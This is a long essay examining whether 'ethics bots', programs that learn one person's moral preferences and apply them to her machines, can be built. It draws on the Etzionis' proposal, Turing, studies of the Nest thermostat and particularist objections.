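# Can ethics bots be built? The argument that machines cannot learn a person's moral preferences, and the argument for trying

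## What an ethics bot is, and what it would mean to build one

An ethics bot is a computer program that infers one person's moral preferences from records of what that person does, then makes the person's machines act on them. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed the idea in 2016, when driverless cars had begun to appear on public roads and scholars were asking which values should guide the cars. The Etzionis argued that a car should follow its owner's values wherever the law leaves a choice open, and they proposed the ethics bot as a way to find out what those values are.

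Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an ethics bot that goes through a car owner's records and finds that she buys recycled paper, drives a Prius, gives money to the Sierra Club (an American environmental organisation), prefers local food and never buys Styrofoam cups. The bot concludes that she highly values protecting the environment. It then instructs her driverless car to refuel only with environmentally friendly petrol, run the air conditioning only in hot weather and turn off the engine at stops. The bot has applied a value it inferred from her other habits to her car, without anyone asking her about air conditioning.

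These records run to many thousands of items, some from the public internet and some from the owner's own computer and other devices. Advertisers already use programs of this kind to work out what people will buy, and the Etzionis say that an ethics bot does much the same for moral choices, except that the results go to the owner's machines. They require the program both to assess the person's preferences and to impose them on the controls of a machine. By that standard, a thermostat that learns a household's habits is already a very simple ethics bot. A marketing firm's dossier is not one, because it controls no machine, and neither is a car with a menu of ethical settings, because it doesn't assess the owner's preferences. The Etzionis also doubt that menus will do, because most people faced with more than a few options leave the default in place, even where the choice is a plain yes or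 no. Making a program switch an air conditioner on and off is ordinary engineering, but it is hard to make one that knows when this owner would think it right to do so.

The 2016 proposal added several features to this minimum. One profile would guide many of a person's machines, on the ground that people bring the same basic values to different pursuits. If the bot found that a man's guiding preference was to serve his own interest, for example, it would send his shopping software to the cheapest seller of the best goods, regardless of the seller's record on wages or pollution. It would let his financial software give to charity only when the tax deductions or goodwill made the gift worthwhile for him. The bot would also update itself regularly as its owner's views changed, and the owner could edit or override the profile at any time. He could also have the bot instruct his car in advance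 to refuse an override during a fit of road rage.

Each feature adds a requirement for the builder. A single profile works only if the preferences a program learns from one area of a person's life also guide that person's choices in other areas. To update the profile, the program must tell whether someone who acts differently has changed their mind or has failed to live up to their own preferences.

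The law, however, narrows the bot's task. Etzioni and Etzioni argue that the bot would not tell a car to speed through a school zone just because its owner does, since legislation has already settled that question. In their view, the bot acts only on choices that lawmakers leave to the individual, such as whether to stop for a hitchhiker or how much room to give pedestrians beyond the legal minimum. They also don't ask the bot to handle freak accidents in which the car must choose whom to hit. In those cases, they would let the car choose at random and have no-fault insurance compensate the injured.

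### Reading preferences and judging right from wrong

Machine ethics, the field that tries to give machines moral guidance, has two main approaches. In the top-down approach, programmers write a moral theory into the machine, such as always doing whatever produces the most happiness overall. In the bottom-up approach, the machine generalises from many cases, either by observing how people behave or by training on their judgements. Etzioni and Etzioni reject both as ways of making a machine that decides moral questions for itself. They object that every moral theory has implications many people find unacceptable. For example, a car programmed to minimise damage might crash into the cheaper of two cars. They also object that a car that learned from drivers in general would learn to tailgate, because observation shows what is common, which may not be what is right.

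They admit that an ethics bot looks very like the bottom-up approach, but they say it differs because the bot adopts no ethics of its own. It "reads" the owner's preferences and passes them on. A moral agent is a being that can make its own moral decisions and answer for them. The owner remains the moral agent, and the bot needs none of a moral agent's attributes to do its job.

*Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan's defence of building artificial moral agents, uses the philosopher James Moor's four-level scale. The first level covers any machine whose operation has ethical consequences, such as a kettle that can scald. The second covers machines with good conduct designed into them, such as a cash dispenser that pays out the correct sum. A machine at the third level represents ethical considerations explicitly and works from them in new situations, and one at the fourth also has consciousness,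 intentionality and free will. An ethics bot does not need the fourth level, but it may need the third. It holds a representation of what its owner thinks right and must apply it to situations that her records do not contain, which takes a good deal of extrapolation as well as "reading". Formosa and Ryan count a neural network trained on ethical data as a possible case of level three.

The Etzionis' distinction still applies, however, to what the bot has to get right. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) point out that "values" can mean either what people find preferable or ethical principles that someone could reasonably defend, and that we learn about the two in different ways. An ethics bot deals only with the first, so whether it succeeds is a matter of fact about its owner. If the owner thinks eating meat is acceptable, a bot that orders steak has made no error, even if eating meat is wrong.

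So the complaint that observation shows only what is common does not count against the bot in its original form, since the bot isn't designed to find the right answer by studying a crowd. A smaller version of the complaint does apply, because observing one woman shows what she commonly does, which may differ from what she thinks she ought to do.

### Moral preferences, revealed and stated

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "a person prefers X to Y". "She values the environment" is not a preference in this sense, because it leaves out what she values the environment above. The car in the example is to run its air conditioning only when the temperature is high, and somebody has to decide how high. The answer depends on how she ranks burning a little less fuel against staying a little cooler,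 and her choice of recycled paper is weak evidence of that ranking.

To build a ranking from single comparisons, theorists usually also assume that preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Real people's preferences may be neither complete nor transitive.

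A moral preference is a person's ranking of possible actions by what they think ought to be done, rather than by what they would enjoy or profit from. Economists have found signs of such rankings in laboratory experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. In 2003 Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher found that responders accepted an offer of two units out of ten more often when the proposer's only alternative had been to keep all ten than when the proposer could have offered an even split. The responder stood to gain the same amount in both cases, so a ranking of outcomes by money alone cannot explain the difference. In *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, a review of this research, Capraro and Perc (2021) explain it by personal norms, which are a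 person's internal standards of right and wrong in a given situation. They distinguish these from what a person believes others approve of and from what others in fact do. An ethics bot should report a person's own norms rather than what her neighbours expect of her.

The same review notes in passing that experimenters can pay people for correctly guessing what others approve of, because those guesses can be checked, but can't pay them for correctly reporting their own norms, because there is nothing to check the reports against. Anyone who wants to grade an ethics bot has the same problem.

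The two obvious places to look for a person's preferences are what they say and what they do. Fujiwara and Campbell (2011), in *Valuation Techniques for Social Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a discussion paper for the British government, explain how economists use both to value things that have no market price. In stated preference methods, economists use questionnaires to ask people, for example, how much they would pay each year for fewer sewage overflows into the Thames. Revealed preference methods use behaviour, such as how much more people pay for a house on a quiet street than for the same house on a noisy one. Fujiwara and Campbell note that both methods assume people have well-defined preferences before anyone measures them.

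The Etzionis mainly favour behaviour over stated preferences as evidence of what a person values. They argue that people have difficulty putting their preferences into words, and that what people say is a poor guide to what they do. A man may say that he attends church regularly while his records show him on the golf course during services. Yet they also imagine an owner who learns from his bot that he has given less to charity over ten years than he thought, and who tells his financial software to give more. The record of his conduct is accurate, but he does not accept it as a statement of what he ought to do. His correction is a stated preference, and the Etzionis let it override the record.

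"Revealed preference" also has a more radical reading. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without any reference to mental states. Hausman (2012), who criticises this view, describes it as the idea that preferences are the ranking implicit in people's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists have largely not followed Samuelson so far. An ethics bot could not use his definition either. If a person's preferences are just her pattern of choices, then the choices she makes from duty, from pleasure and from thrift all go into a single ranking, and nothing identifies the moral part of it. The bot has to treat her conduct as evidence of what she thinks she ought to do, which means it can be wrong about her.

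### Four claims in one

When someone says that ethics bots can be built, they may have any of four claims in mind:

1. The idea is coherent: it contains no contradiction.
2. The answers are computable: there is some program that would give them.
3. The answers are learnable: a program could arrive at them from the data that a person leaves behind.
4. The result would be reliable: accurate enough for the owner to hand over the controls.

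Coherence is the least of these problems. Nothing in the definition of an ethics bot requires it to know the moral preferences of an owner who has none, which would be incoherent. A critic of the idea's coherence would have to argue that the definition implicitly requires something no machine could have, such as moral understanding. The contrast between reading a person's moral preferences and making moral judgments matters here because, if reading them requires being a moral agent, doubts about machine agency become doubts about ethics bots.

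Computability is more demanding in principle, but it is guaranteed for any limited set of questions. Suppose the owner has a definite answer to each of twenty yes-or-no moral questions. There are 2²⁰ possible lists of answers, a little over a million, and one of them is hers. A short program that stores and prints that list exists in the mathematical sense, whether or not anyone ever identifies it. Serious arguments against computability therefore have to be about moral reasoning over an unlimited range of cases. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) offers one, based on Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. It concludes that machines that infer moral principles from the bottom up cannot replicate human-like moral reasoning or count as moral agents. To rule out ethics bots, the argument also needs the premise that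 nobody can predict a person's moral rankings without replicating the reasoning behind them.

The million possible lists become a problem when the bot has to learn which one is the owner's. Suppose her records settle ten of the twenty questions. That leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024, lists that fit the records but differ on the other ten questions. This is a small case of underdetermination, in which the same evidence fits several incompatible accounts of a person's preferences. The bot can choose among the lists only by assuming something about how her answers are related, for example that a person who avoids Styrofoam also minds an idling engine. The assumption may be a good one, but it does not come from the records. The records may be ambiguous even about the first ten questions, since she might have bought a Prius to save money on fuel.

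For some choices there are hardly any records. Etzioni and Etzioni observe that there were only 77 injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013, and that a car would have to follow one person for several lifetimes to learn from such cases how to choose between victims. They mean this as an objection to teaching cars ethics, and they exclude crashes from the decisions the bot would make. But the same reasoning applies to any moral choice a person rarely makes, including some that people care about a great deal.

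Formosa and Ryan respond to a related worry, that we struggle to define ethics in computational form, by pointing to the board game Go. People also struggle to write down the rules for expert play, yet programs have become experts. This seems right as a reply to someone who concludes that no program could follow the rules because we can't state them. It helps less with whether a program could learn a person's moral preferences. Each game of Go ends in a win or a loss that the program can learn from, but an ethics bot would have only its owner's complaints and overrides to go on, and she will not notice every mistake.

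Whether a bot is reliable enough depends on what it is for. Its owner can easily correct a bad air conditioning setting, but if it gives away her savings according to principles she does not hold, correcting it afterwards is too late. A bot that chose correctly nine times in ten might be acceptable for controlling a car's air conditioning but not for managing a bank account, so no single accuracy figure would show that ethics bots in general can or cannot be built.

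Each of the four claims depends on the one before it, with one exception that matters most for the impossibility arguments. An ethics bot could be reliable in daily use even if the full set of its owner's answers were not computable. A proof that no program gives the right answer in *every* case does not show that no program gives it in nearly every case the owner will meet. Turing proved, for example, that no program can determine for all programs whether they will stop, yet this is easy to determine for a great many particular programs.

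The arguments for and against ethics bots therefore often address different claims. We cannot learn from a theorem about computation what anyone's shopping reveals, and an experiment in which a program predicts a person's choices badly does not settle whether the idea of an ethics bot is coherent. A bot that demonstrably worked would establish all four claims at once, at least for the choices on which someone had tested it. Failure would be much harder to interpret, because the builders might have had too few records or a poor method, or the owner might have had no settled preference to find.

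## The argument for building one to find out

The Etzionis did not claim to have shown that an ethics bot would work. In 2016 they wrote that most of what they had in mind did not yet exist, and they conceded that some readers would find it visionary. They argued that people should try to build ethics bots anyway, and their argument has four premises:

1. There seems to be no obvious a priori reason why nobody could build an ethics bot. (An a priori reason would settle the matter without anyone having to try, as a contradiction in the idea would.)
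2. Some very simple ethics bots already exist.
3. Even if builders cannot produce a faithful model of a person's ethical preferences, they can approximate one, and the approximation will improve as the technology does.
4. People cannot give all their machines more than elementary moral guidance without help, so even a weak ethics bot is better than none.

The Etzionis conclude that the best way to test whether anyone can create ethics bots is to invest more in trying.

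### Reasons to want one and reasons to think it possible

People's need for help with their machines is a reason to want an ethics bot, but it is not evidence that one can be built. The Etzionis make a reasonable case that people need this help. People who face many ethical choices in a row get tired and give up, much as a chess player stops looking for the best move and just plays something. They also simplify. A donor might consider a charity's cause, whether it works locally and its reputation for honesty, but ignore its long-term record, a recent change of leadership and its overhead. A program could consider all of these. But if the donor has always ignored changes of leadership, her records contain no evidence of how much weight she would give them, and the program would have to get that weight from somewhere else.

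Restricting the bot to choices that the law leaves open also helps the argument. Etzioni and Etzioni describe these as the choices that society has ruled, rightly or wrongly, not to be significantly harmful, so a bad bot could do only limited damage to anyone but its owner. But they add the condition that nobody comes up with another way to give machines moral guidance. Owners can now give many programs instructions in ordinary sentences, so a weak bot has to improve on those instructions rather than on no guidance at all.

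The other premises do bear on whether ethics bots are possible, but the absence of an obvious a priori obstacle gives only limited support. An obstacle could exist without being obvious, and critics of machine ethics have proposed several. Other obstacles may have nothing to do with logic. For example, there is no contradiction in a program predicting from a woman's grocery receipts whether she will get on with her future son-in-law, but the receipts probably don't contain the information it would need.

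The premise about improvement assumes that builders lack the right technology. In the earlier example of twenty yes-or-no questions, the owner's records settled ten and left 1,024 possible lists of answers. A faster computer with the same records would still have 1,024 lists to choose from. Better technology would help if it gathered new kinds of records or used knowledge of which moral opinions tend to go together in other people. Both are plausible, but how much they would help depends on facts about people as well as on progress in computing.

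That leaves the existing examples as the only positive evidence in the argument.

### The trouble with book and film recommendations

The Etzionis expected critics to reply that all this is beyond AI, and to cite the programs that recommend books and films. Those programs had not done well at predicting what people will enjoy, which looks like a much simpler task than working out what they think is right. The Etzionis answer that arguments about AI swing between hype and despair, with one side citing victories at chess, *Jeopardy!* and Go, and the other citing tasks that are easy for people and hard for computers. They then return to their point that people cannot guide their machines without help, and argue that a weak bot is better than none and that the way to find out whether ethics bots can be built is to try building one.

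The critic doubts that a program can learn moral preferences, and the Etzionis don't answer that doubt by replying that it would be useful if one did. They also can't dismiss recommendation programs as irrelevant, because they compare ethics bots to the programs that advertisers use. If they cite the success of consumer programs as evidence for the proposal, they must also accept the failures of those programs as evidence against it.

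A better answer would question whether taste is easier to learn than moral preferences. Someone may want a comedy on Friday and a war film on Saturday, but she is less likely to change her mind about bribery from one day to the next. That is a guess, and it needs evidence. The Etzionis also suggest that some moral preferences will be easier to learn than others. They expect privacy to be easier than fairness, because most people fall into one of three groups described by the privacy scholar Alan Westin. Fundamentalists keep several email addresses and change their passwords often, pragmatists share information if they get enough in return, and the rest are unconcerned. A program that only has to put its owner in one of three groups needs far less evidence than one that has to rank everything she might do. It could still put her in the wrong group, since she may change her passwords often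 only because her employer requires it.

A year later, Etzioni and Etzioni were more cautious. They called recommendation programs works in progress, said that complex ethical issues would take considerable further work, and suggested viewing ethics bots as a "research agenda" rather than a ready-made product. That description suits the argument better, because people can sensibly fund research that they expect to fail if it is cheap enough and the answer is worth having.

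### Turing's precedent

The Etzionis' way of arguing has a precedent in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where Turing (1950) replied to people who granted that machines could do many things but insisted that nobody would ever make one do X. His examples of X include enjoying strawberries and cream and telling right from wrong. He observed that people usually offered no support for these claims. He thought they were generalizing from the thousands of machines they had seen, each ugly, made for one narrow purpose and useless for any other. Turing considered this sample too small, and compared their reasoning to that of most English children, who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

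Turing also considered an objection closer to ethics bots, that nobody can write down rules for what a person should do in every circumstance. A driver who knows to stop at red and go at green has no rule for a faulty light that shows both. Turing agreed, but distinguished rules of conduct, which people can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which describe how they in fact respond. He knew of no circumstances in which we could say we had searched long enough to conclude that there were no such laws. As with expert play at Go, a program might predict what its owner would think right even if she could never state the rule.

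Turing described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage, and when someone gave it a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried. He was warning against concluding that there are no laws because nobody has found any.

The example also counts against the Etzionis. The program follows a short, exact rule, so its answers are computable, yet Turing was confident that no observer could learn them from examples. A person's moral preferences might likewise follow laws and still be impossible for a program to learn from her records alone. People are presumably easier to predict than Turing's program, since friends often guess one another's moral opinions correctly. Only experiment can show how much easier, which is a reason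 to try building an ethics bot.

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view. He wrote that the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. His friend Robin Gandy said that Turing intended the paper less as a contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda", to make people take seriously what computers might do. The Etzionis' argument also works best as a case for a line of research. But while Turing described an experiment in which an interrogator questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which, the Etzionis do not say what test an ethics bot would have to pass.

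### What a success or a failure would show

A single working ethics bot would prove the Etzionis right, but to prove them wrong by experiment, researchers would have to rule out every possible program working from every kind of record.

Anyone who believes in ethics bots can therefore answer each failure by asking for more investment. Failures do count for something, though, and how much they count depends on how good the attempts were. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it as likely as not that ethics bots are possible. She also thinks that, if they are possible, each serious attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success. After *n* independent failures, the probability that she should give to their being possible is

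0.9ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 1).

One failure lowers the observer's confidence from 50 per cent to about 47. Ten lower it to about 26 per cent, and twenty to about 11. If she had thought each attempt had an even chance of success, five failures would have lowered it to about 3 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why the failure of one weak attempt should hardly change anyone's mind, while a run of failures by strong attempts should. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If ten bots all work from shopping records and all fail, the observer has learned a good deal about whether shopping records are enough, but little about whether diaries or conversations would be.

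A success would be conclusive only if somebody could recognise it, and the Etzionis' own example shows that this is not simple.

### How the Nest thermostat learned

The Etzionis say one ethics bot already exists, the Nest Learning Thermostat. It went on sale in October 2011 for $249, when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 or $40, and by 2017 more than a million people had used it. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) outlines how the original model worked, though Nest did not publish the details of its algorithm.

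One feature, Auto-Schedule, learned from the changes that people made to the temperature. Suppose that the owner turns the dial to 20°C at seven on Monday morning. On the first day of learning, according to Google, which now owns the Nest brand, the thermostat holds that temperature until somebody changes it. It also adds the choice to the schedule that it is building. If she makes a similar change on Tuesday, Auto-Schedule matches the two and creates a set point, which is an entry that calls for a certain temperature at a certain time. It then looks for a pattern to decide whether to repeat the change every day, every weekday or on the same day each week. As Google's *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule* explains, it chooses only temperatures that a person has set at least once. The original model took about a week to produce its first schedule and went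 on revising it with each new adjustment. (Google's rules describe a later version, since Nest redesigned the feature in 2014. The Google thermostat now in its fourth generation uses a successor called Smart Schedule.)

The other feature, Auto-Away, used a motion sensor in the wall unit. If the sensor detected no movement for about two hours, the thermostat switched to a temperature the owner had chosen for an empty house.

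The thermostat meets both of the Etzionis' requirements for an ethics bot, but they anticipate the question of what it has to do with moral values. They answer that it lets people have the temperatures they prefer, whether their values are more or less environmentally conscious. In 2016 they added that it reduces the community's energy use.

The energy savings probably did not come from anything the thermostat had learned about values. Nest Labs' *Nest Learning Thermostat Efficiency Simulation* (2012) attributes them mainly to changing the temperature while people are out or asleep, which requires the device to detect when the house is empty but not to know the owner's opinions about the climate. Nest also introduced a feature, described in Nest Labs' *Seasonal Savings* (2013), that shifts the learned schedule over several weeks until it uses 5 to 10 per cent less heating and cooling on average,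 unless the owner intervenes. SoCalGas, a Californian gas utility, cites Nest's results from Massachusetts in the winter of 2015, when 54 per cent of eligible thermostats completed the process and participants' set points fell by an average of 1.3°F. The environmental goal here came from the manufacturer. The Etzionis themselves mention that many people rejected a more environmentally friendly setting within two degrees of the one they preferred.

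### What people found when they lived with it

Yang and Newman interviewed 23 Nest users in 19 American households between February and September 2012, and ten households also kept a diary for three weeks. The sample was not typical of the public, since 18 of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostat were men, and the participants tended to be well off and keen on technology. Yang and Newman also did not aim to judge whether the Nest was a success or a failure.

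Most participants liked the Nest, largely for its design and because they could control it from a phone. They disagreed about how well it learned. Nine reported that it remembered their settings well enough, and many of these kept regular hours or steady temperatures. Eight found that the learning did not work well. Several complained that it simply memorised their adjustments, when they had hoped for a sensible average. After a week of playing with the dial, one man found his schedule "all over the map". He erased it and started again, this time making no more than three changes a day.

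Another man had turned the temperature down because his pregnant daughter was visiting and disliked hot weather. Doing this for her was as close to a moral choice as anything in the study, but the thermostat could not distinguish it from a change in his own preferences and added it to his routine.

Auto-Away had trouble telling an empty house from one in which people were out of the sensor's range. One participant who was working at home noticed he was getting warm and found that the temperature had reached about 80°F. He switched the feature off, and a week later discovered that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out. Four of the ten diary households wasted energy because the feature did not come on when people left.

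Yang and Newman argue that better sensors and models would not fully close the gap between what a system can sense and what its user intends, because some behaviour is unpredictable and some situations are too rare to form a pattern. They suggest letting users flag an adjustment as an exception so that the system doesn't learn from it. An ethics bot could offer the same option to an owner who has acted against her principles, but she would have to notice this and be willing to admit it.

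For *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014) went back to nine of the households 12 to 21 months after they had installed the Nest. Many of the 15 people they interviewed could not remember when they had last checked the schedule. When the researchers asked them to look, people in four of the nine households found that the thermostat was not doing what they had thought. One man let the house reach 85°F on an ordinary day out but had left the temperature for an empty house at 80°F, so the air conditioning worked harder when he went away for the weekend. A woman who said that the device knew when she and her husband were home, and what temperature they would like, had two Nests, one of which had no schedule. Another user said he trusted the thermostat partly because it "lights up when you put your hand near it".

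These people were content and might never have found the problems if the researchers had not called. Anyone testing an ethics bot would have to remember that an owner who doesn't complain may not have looked for problems. This also weakens the Etzionis' assurance that owners can always override the bot, since they can override only the decisions they notice.

Everyone in the study said they had bought a Nest partly to save energy. But the thermostat learned from their adjustments, and people often adjust a thermostat because they are too hot or too cold. Yang and colleagues point out that a device that relies entirely on its users' direction could end up keeping them comfortable but saving less energy. Several participants said they preferred comfort, so the thermostat may have done what they wanted. With the others, it may have learned what they did when they were cold rather than what they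 would have approved of on reflection, and a list of times and temperatures would look the same in both cases.

### Whether the thermostat counts

A temperature setting does not necessarily express a moral preference. Someone who sets the heating to 18°C may be worried about the climate or the bill, or may just like a cool room. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall*, a report on a pilot in Pasco, Washington, between 2013 and 2015, found that people moved their settings both up and down after getting a Nest thermostat, and that savings varied widely between homes. The Etzionis could take this as a sign that people with different values were getting what they prefer, but it is equally good evidence that some people feel the cold more than others.

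The Nest thermostat also pooled the preferences of everyone who touched the dial. One man in Yang and Newman's study programmed his by hand because he thought his family chose needlessly high or low temperatures, and he didn't want the thermostat to learn from them.

The Etzionis could reply that any preference counts, as long as the machine assesses it and acts on it. Their definition would then cover almost any adaptive device. A phone keyboard that learns which words its owner types would be an ethics bot, and so would a car seat that adjusts to the driver's usual position. Simple ethics bots do exist by this definition, but keyboards and car seats give no reason to expect a program that can learn what somebody thinks is right. If the definition requires moral preferences, the thermostat is at best a doubtful example.

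Perhaps it is only a beginning, and the Etzionis' claim that approximations improve is meant to explain how the rest will be achieved. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel identified the weakness in this kind of reasoning in the 1960s, while criticising optimism about AI, and called it the "first step fallacy". Dreyfus (2012), a philosopher and persistent critic of AI, explains in *A History of First Step Fallacies* that people commit it when they treat limited early success as a valid basis for predicting a project's eventual success. They may have overlooked a serious problem ahead. He compares them to someone who climbs a hill and supposes that by carrying on he will reach the sky.

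The Etzionis make much the same complaint about other people's optimism. They describe an early self-driving vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University that could find its way along a highway after two or three minutes of training from a human driver, and could manage four-lane roads even though it had trained only on roads with one or two lanes. They deny that this is a precedent for learning ethical conduct, because responding to traffic lights is so different from appreciating why one must take special care around a cyclist. Going from the temperature someone likes to the conduct she thinks right is also a large change of subject. The Etzionis would say that an ethics bot doesn't need to appreciate why care is required, since it only reads what its owner prefers, but it has to make that change whether or not it is a moral agent.

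Bar-Hillel's point limits what we can infer from early success, but it doesn't show that the later steps are impossible. Dreyfus went further and wrote that there was no reason to think AI even possible, a judgement that now looks wrong. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), a polemical reply to Dreyfus's earlier work, has a section on which parts of his theses are empirical and which are a priori. The warning about first steps is empirical, because whether an early success leads to further progress depends on the case.

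Extrapolating from weak early programs made sense in chess. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, so Simon was right that it would happen, but his date was thirty years too early. The extrapolation made sense because the same measure applied to weak and strong programs: a better program beat better players. No such measure connects the Nest to an ethics bot. Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014) reports the redesigned thermostat's performance as energy saved, 23.1 per cent for cooling and 19.5 per cent for heating in the company's own simulations. Engineers could keep raising those figures without making the thermostat any better at predicting what its owner thinks she ought to do.

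The best reply on the Etzionis' behalf is that a thermostat doesn't need to identify anyone's moral reasons. If a woman who lives alone keeps her house at 16°C all winter because she worries about the climate, her setting already reflects how she weighs the climate against her own comfort. A thermostat that repeats the setting acts on her moral preference without identifying it. This seems right, and it would apply to any choice that recurs in much the same form, such as a monthly donation. But the reply fails when the bot has to apply what it has learned to a new kind of choice. To run her car's air conditioning based on her heating habits, the bot would need information about whether she keeps the house cold for the sake of the climate or to save money. The thermostat setting can't provide that, because it would be 16°C in both cases.

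The Nest shows that a program can learn a household's settings from the household's own adjustments, without written instructions, and use them to run a machine well enough that many people leave it in charge. But it controlled a single quantity that people adjusted often, and its mistakes usually caused nothing worse than an uncomfortable afternoon or some wasted electricity. It never had to make a moral choice for an owner who had not already made a similar one.

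## The argument that morality cannot be learned by a machine

The Etzionis see no obvious a priori obstacle to building an ethics bot. Many philosophers think there is one to building moral machines, which would decide moral questions for themselves. Some argue that rules cannot capture moral judgement. Others argue that a moral judgement must belong to somebody with a life and a conscience, or that facts about how people behave cannot establish how they should behave. The Etzionis accept much of this and leave moral judgement to the owner, but they think a program could still learn the owner's preferences. To refute them, a critic has to show that whatever makes moral questions hard for a machine to judge also makes a person's answers hard for it to predict.

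### Judgement that rules cannot capture

Aristotle thought that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part" and that judging particular cases depends on perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* suggests that he might reasonably count as the forefather of particularism, the view that good moral judgement does not depend on principles.

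John McDowell gave the modern argument in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). He imagines someone trying to turn everything she knows about how to live well into a set of rules. He argues that, however careful she was, she would find cases where applying the rules mechanically struck her as wrong. This could happen even if she hadn't changed her mind, because the rules never contained everything she understood.

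McDowell disputes the idea that anyone who judges consistently must be following a rule, even one she can't state. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein in which a teacher asks a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does well up to 1,000 but then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, convinced that he is still doing the same thing. The teacher can offer a second rule to explain the first, but the pupil could misunderstand that one too. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic, people agree because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. If so, a kind person can be consistent without having a formula for kindness.

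Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, adds that the same consideration can count in favour of one action and against another. *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, a summary of his views, gives two examples. It is generally good to tell the truth, but it would be regrettable to willingly tell a Gestapo agent even the time of day. It is usually good to return what you have borrowed, but wrong to return it to a lender who stole it. Strong particularists therefore regard principles, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, as "at best crutches", which a morally sensitive person would not need and which might lead her into error. Even Brad Hooker, who thinks particularism is false and harmful, grants in his own *Moral Particularism* (1999) that the best decisions often come from sensitive people who attend closely to the details, and that every attempt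 so far to reduce morality to a list of strictly ranked rules has been implausible.

The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser turned this into an objection to autonomous weapons, which operate without direct human control. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) explains their reasoning. Such a weapon would have to replicate human moral judgement. Because programmers give robots step-by-step instructions, a robot could do this only if moral judgement reduced to an exhaustive list of principles. Particularists say it doesn't, so no programmer could build a weapon that judges as people do.

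### Two kinds of rule

The argument's weak point is the step from instructions to principles. A learning program does follow instructions, but they are instructions to multiply some numbers, compare the result with an example and adjust the numbers. None of them is about promises or cruelty. One of the simplest methods stores a person's verdicts on, say, a thousand past cases and gives each new case the verdict on the stored case that most resembles it, without looking for a general rule. McDowell could fairly ask how the program measures resemblance, since he thinks people agree about what resembles what only because they share a way of life. The program can learn this measure from the person's verdicts too, although it will need more of them.

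*Do androids dream of being good people* (2023), an essay on what machine ethics can teach us about human ethics, objects that learning makes no real difference, because a trained machine still follows a code mechanically, whether a programmer wrote the code or the machine extracted it from data. This is true in the sense that the finished program turns each description of a case into a verdict in a fixed way. But McDowell's claim was about principles that a person could state and apply, and a table of a million numerical weights is nothing like one. To rule out learning, the critic needs the stronger claim that no program could match a person's verdicts from descriptions of the cases.

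Critics of machine ethics also disagree about whether morality consists of rules. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, describe moral reasoning as fundamentally rule-based. Anyone who can think that it is wrong for Jane to lie gratuitously to Mary can also think that it is wrong for Mary to lie gratuitously to Jane. They cite an argument from 1988 that networks which learn only by association cannot make this step without further resources. Purves and colleagues worry that morality needs something other than the rules machines have, whereas Kim and colleagues worry that some learning machines have only associations and so lack the rules morality needs. Researchers can test Kim and colleagues' worry by giving a program both sentences about Jane and Mary, and current language models have no trouble with examples this simple.

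Dancy's reversals do not establish the stronger claim either. Let *r* be 1 if an action returns a borrowed object and *s* be 1 if the lender stole that object, with each 0 otherwise. The formula *r*(1 − 2*s*) scores returning the object as 1 if the lender did not steal it and −1 if he did, so it exactly represents the change from a reason for the action to a reason against it. A program can represent this change if it allows features to interact, but not if it gives every feature a fixed weight.

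Reversals do give the bot more to learn. If it describes each case by twenty yes-or-no features and each has a fixed weight, it has 20 numbers to learn. If any two features can interact, as borrowing and theft do here, there are 190 more, and if any three can, there are another 1,140. If every combination can have its own effect, the bot needs more than a million numbers, one for every possible case. It could then learn nothing about a new case from its owner's verdicts on the others. Particularism that extreme would prevent any ethics bot from learning its owner's morality, but it would also prevent a child from learning right from wrong.

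### How children manage it

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made roughly this reply to particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with someone who learns that an action involved breaking a promise and concludes that it was wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and decides that it was right. Finally she learns that many more people died as a result, and goes back to her first opinion. Her verdict changes each time because she has learned another plain fact.

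They then ask how anyone could have learned to do this. A child sees a finite number of examples of right actions, then applies the word "right" to actions unlike any she has seen, and other people mostly understand her. If right actions had nothing in common that a factual description could capture, the examples could not have taught her how to apply the word to new actions. So there must be a pattern, even if nobody can put it into words, and a program might be able to learn it too.

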